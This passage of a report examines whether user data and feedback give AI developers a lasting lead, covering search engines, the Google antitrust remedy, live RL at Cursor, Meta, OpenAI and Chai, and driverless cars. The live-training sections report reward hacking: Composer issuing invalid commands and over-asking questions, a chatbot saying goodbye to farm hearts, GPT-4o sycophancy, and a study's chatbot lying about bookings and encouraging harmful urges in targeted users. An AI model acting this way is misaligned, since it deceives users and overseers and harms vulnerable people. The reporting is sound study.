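Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, also studied Yahoo but looked at individual keywords. Search results for a keyword improved as more people searched for it, and they improved faster when Yahoo knew more about each searcher. Linking one person's searches can show, for instance, that three differently worded searches were for the same thing. A rule against linking searches could therefore slow learning even if the number of searches stayed the same.

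The measured effects are fairly similar. Schäfer and Sapi found that click-through rose by 3 to 5 percentage points as a keyword went from 1 to 5,000 searches, while the Bing curve rises by 6.1 points. Between 300 and 1,900 searches, the Bing curve rises by 1.5 points. Di He and colleagues, who compared the logs of two large search engines in 2017, found a gain of about 2 points.

The researchers disagree mainly about how much such gains matter. More data would still improve results substantially for most searches on a small engine, and people rating the results can see the difference, but this is true of far fewer searches on Bing. Most of the gain doesn't show up in market share, because users choose engines out of habit and know little about the alternatives.

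### More products or more time

Data can also grow in different directions. Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, tested this with Amazon's forecasts of demand for its products. Statistical theory suggests that forecast error should fall roughly in line with

1/√N + 1/√T

where N is the number of products and T is the number of periods for which Amazon has sold each one. On this formula, quadrupling both would halve the error, but quadrupling only one would leave the other term as large as before.

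Bajari and colleagues found that a longer sales history improved Amazon's forecasts for a product, with diminishing returns, while adding products to the same category made almost no difference. The forecasts also improved over the years for reasons that neither longer histories nor additional products explained, which suggests that better models and technology helped.

A longer history helped Amazon, but Yahoo seemed to manage with a shorter one, probably because the two companies were predicting different things. Old data are useful when they contain a pattern that recent data lack. A retailer needs more than three months of sales to tell whether a product sells better at Christmas, but a search engine may need only three months of clicks to learn which page answers a common question.

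The Amazon result suggests that starting late can be a bigger disadvantage for a firm that accepts safety constraints than offering a narrower range. A retailer that enters a category a year late has a year less history for every product in it, but declining to sell some products takes away little of what it knows about the rest. Whether the same holds for AI depends on how much a model's learning from one use helps it with others.

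### The order to share Google's data

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising. Google had paid browser makers, phone makers and carriers to make it the default search engine, including $20 billion to Apple in 2022. The US Department of Justice, which won the ruling, summarises his reasoning in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). According to the brief, he found that the contracts covered half of all searches in the market and kept rivals from getting the queries they needed to improve. He described a loop in which Google's partners kept choosing it because it had the better product and earned more from advertising.

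American courts try to deny a company the "fruits" of its violation. In September 2025, Mehta ruled that scale was one of these fruits, along with revenue and freedom from competitive threats. Google argued that he should first work out how much of its scale came from the illegal contracts, but he declined to require this. He ordered Google to give qualified competitors:

- a one-time copy of certain data from its search index;
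- certain data from users' searches, which Google uses to improve its own results;
- search results and text advertisements for five years, on commercial terms.

Competitors may use Google's results for at most 40% of their queries in the first year, and a smaller share each year after that, so that they have to build their own engines. Mehta also narrowed the government's data-sharing proposal to protect the incentive to innovate. Hagiu and Wright's model supports this caution. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to ban all payments for default status.

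The order bars Google from using the same kind of exclusive contract for its own generative AI products. It also lets AI companies qualify for Google's search data and results if they meet security and privacy standards and plan to invest and compete in search. Mehta saw these companies as a possible threat to Google's dominance. The order makes Google share what it learned from search, but does not treat conversations with chatbots as a fruit of the violation.

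Both sides appealed. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports Google's central argument, that "competition on the merits" never violates antitrust law. Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) announces the group's brief supporting reversal, which argues that nobody has shown that forced sharing would remedy the violation and that the order covers AI markets that were never part of the trial. The government wants the appeals court to reconsider the ban on payments.

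In May 2026, Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeal. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), he reasoned that the sharing was still months away, so nobody could yet show concrete harm from it, and Google may ask again. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that by late October, Google was telling his court that the enforcers' plans went beyond the order. The two sides had asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December, so the order's future was still undecided at the start of December.

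Mehta's order would change appropriability by raising s, the share of Google's experience that its rivals can use, without their having to copy Google's products. But Allcott and colleagues' simulation suggests that a higher s may do little for competition when one more click adds so little and most users never compare engines. The order could do more for a small entrant than for Bing, and the search results it provides would help the entrant immediately, before it had learned anything.

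Court-ordered data sharing is also a slow remedy. The government sued Google in 2020, and the order depended on proof that Google had broken the law. An AI developer that gained its data lawfully by being permissive would not face such an order, and a developer that did face one could be several generations of models ahead before it had to share anything. The European Union's Digital Markets Act doesn't require proof of a violation, and since March 2024 it has given competing search engines the right to request data on users' queries from the largest ones.

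### From search to chatbots and agents

Diminishing returns on common requests probably apply to AI too, so a constrained developer with a fifth of a rival's users may handle those requests almost as well. Arrow's view of learning implies that the developer loses more from constraints that keep out unusual problems than from having fewer users. A developer that admits fewer customers but lets them do anything may learn more than one that serves everybody but blocks whole fields of work.

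However, a search engine learns mostly about particular queries, whereas training a language model changes parameters that it uses for every task. Training on a correction to one program may help the model avoid similar mistakes in programs that no user has shown it. This makes each piece of feedback more valuable, but feedback on any particular rare case less necessary. An AI developer can also pay experts to write difficult problems and answers, while Cliqz could hardly have paid people to guess what searchers wanted from millions of rare queries.

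Chatbots and agents also produce different usage data from search engines. A searcher chooses from a list of pages that other people wrote, and the choice gives information about every page on the list. A chatbot usually gives one answer, and an agent may work for hours before its user sees anything. If the work fails, the user may not know which step went wrong. A log of agents' work can contain far more information than a log of clicks, but it is harder to learn from.

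Users' weak response to search quality may not carry over to AI either. Search is free, and a slightly worse result delays the user by a few seconds. A company that uses an agent to write software can measure how often the agent fails and has good reason to pay for a better one. So m is probably higher for such customers than for people searching the web, and a modest gain from feedback could then win considerably more business.

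Search data can also help chatbots directly. A chatbot that looks up facts on the web needs a search engine that finds the right page, and Google's click data could improve that engine. The chatbot's answers would become more accurate without any improvement in the underlying model.

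## Live tests of AI products trained on users' reactions

The search experiments measured how much a product improves with more data on its users. Some AI companies retrain their models on users' reactions and then A/B test the new versions. The results depend on which reactions the company rewards. A programmer who keeps suggested code usually has some reason to think it works, while someone who gives a chatbot's reply a heart may just have enjoyed reading it.

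### Teaching a code-completion model when to stay silent

Cursor, a code editor now owned by SpaceX, has a feature called Tab that predicts what a programmer will do next. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the Tab model either suggests an edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key, or shows nothing. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor trains the model on the record of accepted and rejected suggestions.

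Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and even a perfect model could not always predict what someone intends to do, so it has to learn when to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competitor to Cursor, used a separate filter for this. Parth Thakkar examined Copilot in 2022 and found that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the last suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to do this, using online reinforcement learning.

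In a simplified version of Cursor's method, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for a suggestion is above zero only when p, its chance of acceptance, is more than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so showing nothing is better in that case. Training for the highest reward therefore produces a model that makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above that threshold. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

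The training method uses the model's recent behavior to estimate which parameter changes would increase its reward. That estimate is valid only for the version that produced the data, because an updated model will make different suggestions and the old data doesn't include programmers' reactions to them. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, Tab handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

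The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but programmers saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. If they had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, for example, the number they rejected would have fallen by about 30%.

The model made a fifth fewer suggestions without losing useful ones, so it became much better at judging when to interrupt. The figures don't show that it could write code the previous version couldn't.

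### A new version every five hours

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a coding agent built on an open-weight model. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code across a whole project. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real sessions avoids having to simulate that person, which is a strong argument for deployment feedback.

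In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from sessions with the current version and converts users' reactions into rewards. It updates the model, runs tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Even with fresh data, the reward is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

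In Cursor's A/B test of improvements to Composer 1.5, agents' edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. Latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. How often edits stay in the code is a fairly close measure of capability, because programmers have little reason to keep code that doesn't work. But the gain is small, and Cursor didn't publish margins of error or the amount of data behind it, so nobody can calculate a learning rate from it.

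Cursor also measured its own product, as did nearly all the companies that have published live tests of this kind. Companies have less reason to publish a test in which training on user data achieved nothing, so the published results probably make such training look more effective than it usually is.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer's training also produced two cases of reward hacking. The first involved the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, which let Composer avoid the negative reward it could receive for failing a task. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on purpose when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

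The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could postpone a risky edit by asking the user a question, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wanted Composer to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward did not penalize asking too many questions. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

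Both problems follow from the reward scheme that made Tab work. Cursor deliberately gave Tab a reward of zero for staying silent so that it would avoid likely failures, but accidentally left Composer two other ways to score zero. An agent can also have a larger share of its edits kept by avoiding difficult ones, without getting better at programming. The 2.28% gain is therefore good evidence of capability only if Composer kept attempting equally difficult edits.

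Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulations, because a model can exploit every step between the user and the reward. They also think it is more likely to be caught, because people trying to finish their work object when the agent stops helping. That is plausible for programming, where a broken command soon becomes obvious, but less so when users cannot see the failure, as in Kongsilp's customer-service test, or when they enjoy it.

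### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has tested rewarding its Meta AI chatbot for replies that users like. Users can react to a reply with a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million examples to train a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart. They combined this model's score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried three weights for the heart score. In a live test, users sent each version at least a million prompts.

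| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% figure is imprecise, with a plausible range from less than 1% to almost 19%, but the 28% gain is very unlikely to be due to chance.

As users gave more heart reactions, helpfulness scores from a model trained on experts' judgements fell. Most of the visible change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful. Heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

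The growing number of goodbyes was another reward hack. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye on every turn to someone who was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

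Training on hearts also conflicts with some safeguards. Users seldom react warmly to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. Safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. A developer that removed the safety reward might have earned more hearts, but nothing in Meta's results suggests that its model would have become more capable.

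The reward model predicted popularity very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. A cautious developer could use such a model to compare versions privately and release only the best one, but would still need some users' reactions to train it.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

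OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published shortly after the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

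OpenAI had released the update partly because the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Most of the company's other tests also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later said this was "the wrong call" and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B results look good.

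This account is more credible than most reports companies write about themselves because it describes a failure. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so the company cannot determine how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Wide release helped OpenAI find a problem within days that its tests had missed, and realise how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. However, the company had discussed the risk of sycophancy before the release and could have tested for it without exposing hundreds of millions of people to it. It also published what went wrong, so its rivals could learn from the mistake without repeating it.

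### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to improve the app with data from its users, and names a data flywheel as the next goal. The researchers left the chatbot itself unchanged. It wrote four possible replies to each user message, and a small reward model picked the one to send.

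Chai trained reward models to predict different reactions and tried them on groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. The table shows the change compared with having no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
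| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that produced the longest conversations had the lowest user retention. Two measures of engagement can therefore favour different versions of a product, and neither shows whether the chatbot became more capable or benefited its users. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper from Chai, acknowledges that retention may not measure what a developer wants to know. Its alternative is the average time each visitor spends on the app, which is also a measure of engagement.

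Chai also found that, between 62,000 and 24 million training examples, each tenfold increase added about 11.4 percentage points to the improvement in conversation length, and the gains had not levelled off. With all 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, although roughly 14 points of that came from changing how much of the conversation the reward model could read.

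This learning curve is very flat. Ten times as much data raises the improvement in conversation length from 50% to about 61%, which makes conversations 7.6% longer. If conversation length measures quality, b is about 0.03, almost the same as the estimate for Bing. Tripling the data would make conversations 3.6% longer. Without spillover, a lead would grow through the flywheel only if an app with 1% longer conversations attracted about 36% more use.

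The exponent could be higher for other methods. A small reward model choosing among four replies can improve the chatbot's answers only to a limited extent, and retraining the chatbot directly might make better use of the data. The paper also looks unfinished, with the letter X in place of several numbers.

Chai also found that conversations became 3% shorter when it delayed replies by one second, and 6% shorter when it delayed them by two. Composer's lower latency may therefore explain part of the fall in dissatisfied replies from users. Any developer can make its product faster by buying more computing power, without learning anything from its users.

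### Learning which users to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied a more serious risk than flattery. They used language models to simulate the users, because testing a chatbot trained on user feedback on real people could have harmed them. The chatbot was the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. The researchers repeatedly had it talk to the simulated users, collected positive and negative ratings, and retrained it on those ratings.

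Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs, and the chatbot learned to encourage these urges because users rewarded it for doing so.

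At first, all the simulated users in this second setting rewarded such encouragement. Williams and colleagues then reduced the proportion to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them and encouraged only them, and it gave everyone else suitable advice. An A/B test that reports averages could easily miss this, because 98% of users would see no change. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed little or no sign of a problem.

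Paid annotators can provide better feedback than users, partly because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it cannot adapt to that person's weaknesses. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, and a chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations has even more information about them.

The remedies worked only partly. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training data, the chatbot did better on standard tests but still often gave harmful advice, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations often worked better. In the booking setting, however, this led the chatbot to switch from lying about bookings to the subtler tactic of trying to talk users out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

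These experiments show that training on ratings can produce manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues chose situations in which manipulation would earn higher ratings, and the language models they used to simulate users may react differently from people. The largest model they tested had 27 billion parameters. In the live tests at Meta and OpenAI, real users also rewarded pleasing replies over helpful ones, which confirms part of the mechanism.

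### Whether conversations make models more capable

Most of these tests measure popularity, but two recent studies looked for wider improvements. One of them, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), describes a way to train models on real conversations, using users' replies and their history. Training on the replies improved performance on reasoning and other tasks.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for training a model on the messages users send after its answers. If a user complains that an answer ignored half of the question, the model can often produce a better answer after reading the complaint. The method trains the model to give that better answer without seeing the complaint first. The method improved how well the model followed instructions on standard tests and did not harm its other abilities.

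These results support the second of the four conditions, that feedback raises capability. They are much weaker evidence that a developer would keep the gain to itself. The 2026 study used training data from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so a developer with no users could have done the same. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used a fixed set of data, so neither result required a flywheel. The paper's prediction of much larger gains from continuous learning remains untested.

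Training a model for conversation can also reduce its other abilities, as Meta found with its AI characters. Nie and colleagues compared the seventh version of their model with the Llama model they started from. The score fell from 68.0% to 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and from 86.0% to 66.6% on a programming test. This version came before the public launch, so data from millions of users did not cause the fall. But if a product becomes more popular while its model gets worse at mathematics, its popularity is a poor guide to capability.

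In the same project, the model learned a useful skill from deployment. It had often answered in English when people wrote in Hindi. Meta found these failures in live traffic, used them to build training examples and corrected its reward model's bias toward English. On a difficult set of test cases, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%.

Meta needed Hindi-speaking users to discover this problem, but a developer with far fewer customers could also have found it if some of them wrote in Hindi.

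Fresh data are also worth more than old data. Nie and colleagues trained one copy of a model on recent user messages to the latest version and another on messages to earlier versions. The copy trained on recent data achieved 10.6% greater depth of engagement. Cursor needs fresh data for a similar reason. Because old conversations lose value, much as Lockheed's experience did, starting late does less lasting damage than permanently having fewer users.

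The need to filter feedback can increase the advantage of having many users. Kongsilp tested a judge that accepted an attempt only when the user had given a clear verdict on it. For two weeks, four of the five models trained this way did nearly as well as models trained on the true outcomes. By day 60, they had declined to the level of models that judged their own work. They declined because they had too few lessons, though the lessons were still mostly correct. A developer with many users can discard most of their reactions and still have enough to train on.

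### Whether fewer safeguards would have brought better data

None of these companies ran the most direct test, which would be to remove a safeguard for some users and measure what the model later learned from them. Any answer is therefore an inference, and it varies by safeguard.

Blocking dangerous requests would probably have removed very little of these products' useful training data, which came from ordinary activities such as editing code or writing in Hindi. The loss could be greater for a product whose customers do sensitive work, such as security research, because the blocked requests may be the most useful for training.

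Limits on what a developer rewards in training may even help the developer. If Meta had refused to train its chatbot on hearts, the chatbot would have been less popular but more helpful. OpenAI would have been better off if it had listened to its testers and held back the GPT-4o update. It would have missed only a few days of reactions to a version it then withdrew, and those reactions are of limited use for training a different version.

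Privacy limits more clearly reduce the data available for training. Cursor trains on users' sessions, so a customer who forbids this contributes nothing. With over 400 million requests a day, Cursor could lose many customers' data and still fill its batches by waiting longer. A smaller company might have to wait so long that the data goes stale.

Delays before release could harm this kind of learning most. A developer that can release a version every five hours could in principle make about 1,750 updates a year. One that spends four weeks reviewing every version can make only 13, and its reviewers would be examining a model trained on month-old data. A constrained developer would have to find another method or exempt small updates from the full review.

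Cursor tests every version automatically within its five-hour cycle, which suggests a compromise. Those tests check for worse performance rather than dangerous behaviour, but a developer could add safety tests that run just as quickly. The risk is that quick tests miss the most important problems. OpenAI had expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle, and afterwards concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

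### Popular and bankrupt

Engagement could help a permissive developer by bringing in revenue, even if it is a poor measure of capability. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI versions of their favourite characters, did not get this benefit, and it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *Character.AI破产启示录* (杨, 2026) reports that the company had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on the service, but only about 139,000 of them paid for a subscription.

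PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out that computing costs rise with every conversation. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. In 2026 it cut computing costs to about $7 million a month, still more than its revenue in any month. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) reports that monthly advertising revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months, far too little to cover the company's costs.

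Harm to users added to Character.ai's losses. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* describes lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service. Fortune (2025) reported in October that the company would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats, partly because of pressure from regulators.

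Character.ai's bankruptcy does not prove that permissiveness ruined the company. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the filings named legal costs as one cause but described the business as unsustainable even without them. A more careful company with the same costs and few paying customers might also have failed. The late ban on open-ended chats for teenagers may have reduced use, which makes it harder to tell how much the company lost because of the harm and how much because of the safeguard. Richer companies can also afford to run a popular chatbot at a loss for years.

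Although Character.AI had data from its users' conversations, it stopped developing its own base models to save money and adapted other developers' open-weight models instead. The data may have helped with the adaptation, but they did not make the company easy to sell. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. According to 杨, none of 28 potential buyers would take over the whole company, and Disney agreed only to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of its intellectual property.

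## Driverless cars: fleet size, caution and results

Driverless cars have a longer record than chatbots, and the two best-known American developers gathered experience in very different ways. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, to ordinary car owners. FSD steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Alphabet's Waymo runs a taxi service with its own cars. It began with a small fleet in areas it had mapped in detail, tested the cars with trained drivers at the wheel, and removed the drivers in stages.

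Tesla's and Waymo's safety constraints differ most clearly in who may use unfinished driving software on public roads. Tesla lets its customers use it, while Waymo limited it to trained staff. Waymo started in 2009 as a Google project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It still enters new places cautiously. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) describes a plan to map a city's streets and test there with specialist drivers.

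### Supervised and driverless miles

Tesla's annual supervised mileage grew from about 6 million miles in 2021 to 670 million in 2023 and 4.25 billion in 2025, according to Teslarati (2026). The running total had reached 13 billion miles by August 2026, including 5 billion in cities, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Hits 13 Billion Miles as User Base Reaches 1.5 Million* (2026). Particle.news' *Tesla’s FSD Supervised Fleet Tops 10 Billion Miles, Hitting Musk’s Data Target* puts the pace at about 29 million miles a day.

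Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Tesla's customers cover that distance with FSD in less than ten days.

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. It launched a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human monitor in each. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that the company reached 1 million miles in early September. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) notes that the figure may include supervised trips. Waymo's fleet estimate in the table comes from *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026).

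| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Miles supervised by customers | None | 13 billion (August) |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million (June) | 1 million (September), at most 10 million (December) |
| Robotaxis | 4,000 to 4,500 (October) | More than 1,300 (December) |
| Where they operate | 15 US metropolitan areas (October) | Mostly Texas and Florida (December) |

Waymo also provided 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Nearly half of the miles had no passenger on board. These empty miles can still provide training data, but they bring in no fares.

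Waymo has the larger driverless service, even though Tesla's supervised total is about 48 times Waymo's driverless total in miles. If every mile were equally useful, Tesla's product would be about 3.5 times as good as Waymo's under the earlier illustration with a steep learning curve (b = 0.32) and no spillover. So either the curve is much flatter, or a supervised mile is much less useful than a driverless one, or something other than mileage matters more.

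### Crash rates

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities, excluding freeways. Through June 2026, its driverless cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. They had 95% fewer crashes per mile involving serious injury or death.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, checked Waymo's record independently. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers. The gap was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. Human drivers in the United States have somewhat more than one death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles are too few to show much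 about fatal crashes.

These figures do not show crash rates falling steadily with experience. Waymo (2023) counted two police-reportable collisions in its first million driverless miles, too few to establish a rate. Waymo's researchers found about 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% reduction over 271.3 million miles. The comparison method has changed since then, and the cars now drive in more places. Waymo may have used what it learned to expand its service while keeping the risk about the same.

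No comparable rate exists for Tesla's robotaxis. As IIHS explains, companies must report crashes involving automated cars to the federal government but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage regularly enough to calculate a rate. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covers a period when human monitors accompanied the cars. In July 2026, Tesla claimed 380,000 driverless miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). That is a very short distance for judging safety. At the rate Waymo gives for human drivers in its cities, a person would have a better than even chance of driving that far without a crash that set off an airbag.

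Tesla publishes more about FSD with a driver watching. It reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Reuters investigated such claims in a report that Carrier Management (2026) republished. Tesla had counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but compared them with all crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Tesla had earlier claimed that its systems were ten times safer, but a former government statistician found that a like-for-like comparison reduced the factor to about three. Tesla's cars are also much newer than the average American car, which makes them safer with or without FSD.

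Tesla considers a comparison within its own fleet more valid. Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its applications for regulatory exemptions, reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. This comparison removes most of the difference between cars, but the trips still differ because drivers can turn FSD off when traffic becomes difficult. The comparison also measures the software and an attentive person together, so it cannot show how safe FSD would be alone.

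The latest crash reports are harder to interpret. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts 950 crashes from January to September 2026 in which airbags deployed in Teslas using driver assistance, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead, a persistent critic of Tesla, argues that crashes rose faster than mileage. But a larger share of FSD driving now takes place in cities, where crashes are more frequent, which could explain some of the increase.

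### Why some miles are worth more than others

Sensors determine what a car can record. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Tesla relies on cameras and must infer distance from the images. BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch* reports Waymo's argument that fully driverless cars need several kinds of sensor to be safe at scale. If sun glare blinds a camera, footage of the same moment from a million other cameras may not show what was there.

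Most driving is also repetitive. A system trained on thousands of miles of straight road in good weather gains little from another hundred. It may learn much more from a child running out between parked cars, but even a huge fleet encounters few such events, and the developer still has to find them in its recordings. Tesla employs data labellers who mark up video clips and pass problems on to engineers. Reuters reported that the staff in its Utah office had doubled to about 300 before the Austin launch. In 2025, FSD covered nearly 40,000 miles a day for each of those employees. Software can do much of the sorting, but people still have to decide what the car should have done.

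When a driver takes over from Tesla's FSD, the recording shows a possible mistake and a human correction. This is probably the most valuable feedback Tesla gets from supervised driving. However, the driver may have taken over out of nervousness or to stop for coffee, and nobody knows what the car would have done otherwise. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to correct its decisions, so it reveals problems, such as getting stuck, that a human driver would prevent. Those miles are useful only if the car is already safe enough to drive without supervision.

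With simulation, engineers can turn one recorded event into thousands of practice runs. They can replay a near miss and let the software choose a different action, or make the other driver brake a second later. This greatly helps a developer with few cars, but only if the simulated road users react like real ones.

### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo has measured how driving models improve with more data and computing power. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters. Each model had to predict where up to eight road users would go in the next 11 seconds, given five seconds of movement, a map of the road and the state of the traffic lights.

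For the best model at each computing budget, prediction error followed

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(−b)

where C is the computing power used for training, a and b are positive constants, and L∞ is an error that more computing does not remove. The floor may be real, because people on the road are partly unpredictable, but it may also come from the limited data or from the simplified description of the scene that the models received.

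Baniodeh and colleagues also worked out how to divide extra computing power between a bigger model and more data. With ten times the computing power, the best model was about 4.3 times as large and used about 2.8 times as many training examples. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left more computing power for processing examples. They suggest that driving models may need especially large amounts of data because unusual situations are so rare. This supports the idea that driving data raise capability.

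Lower prediction error also led to better driving in simulation. The researchers adapted the models to plan a route for one car and ran them in 30-second scenes. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. Failures fell as training used more computing power. The tests covered too small a range to establish a law and did not measure crashes on real roads.

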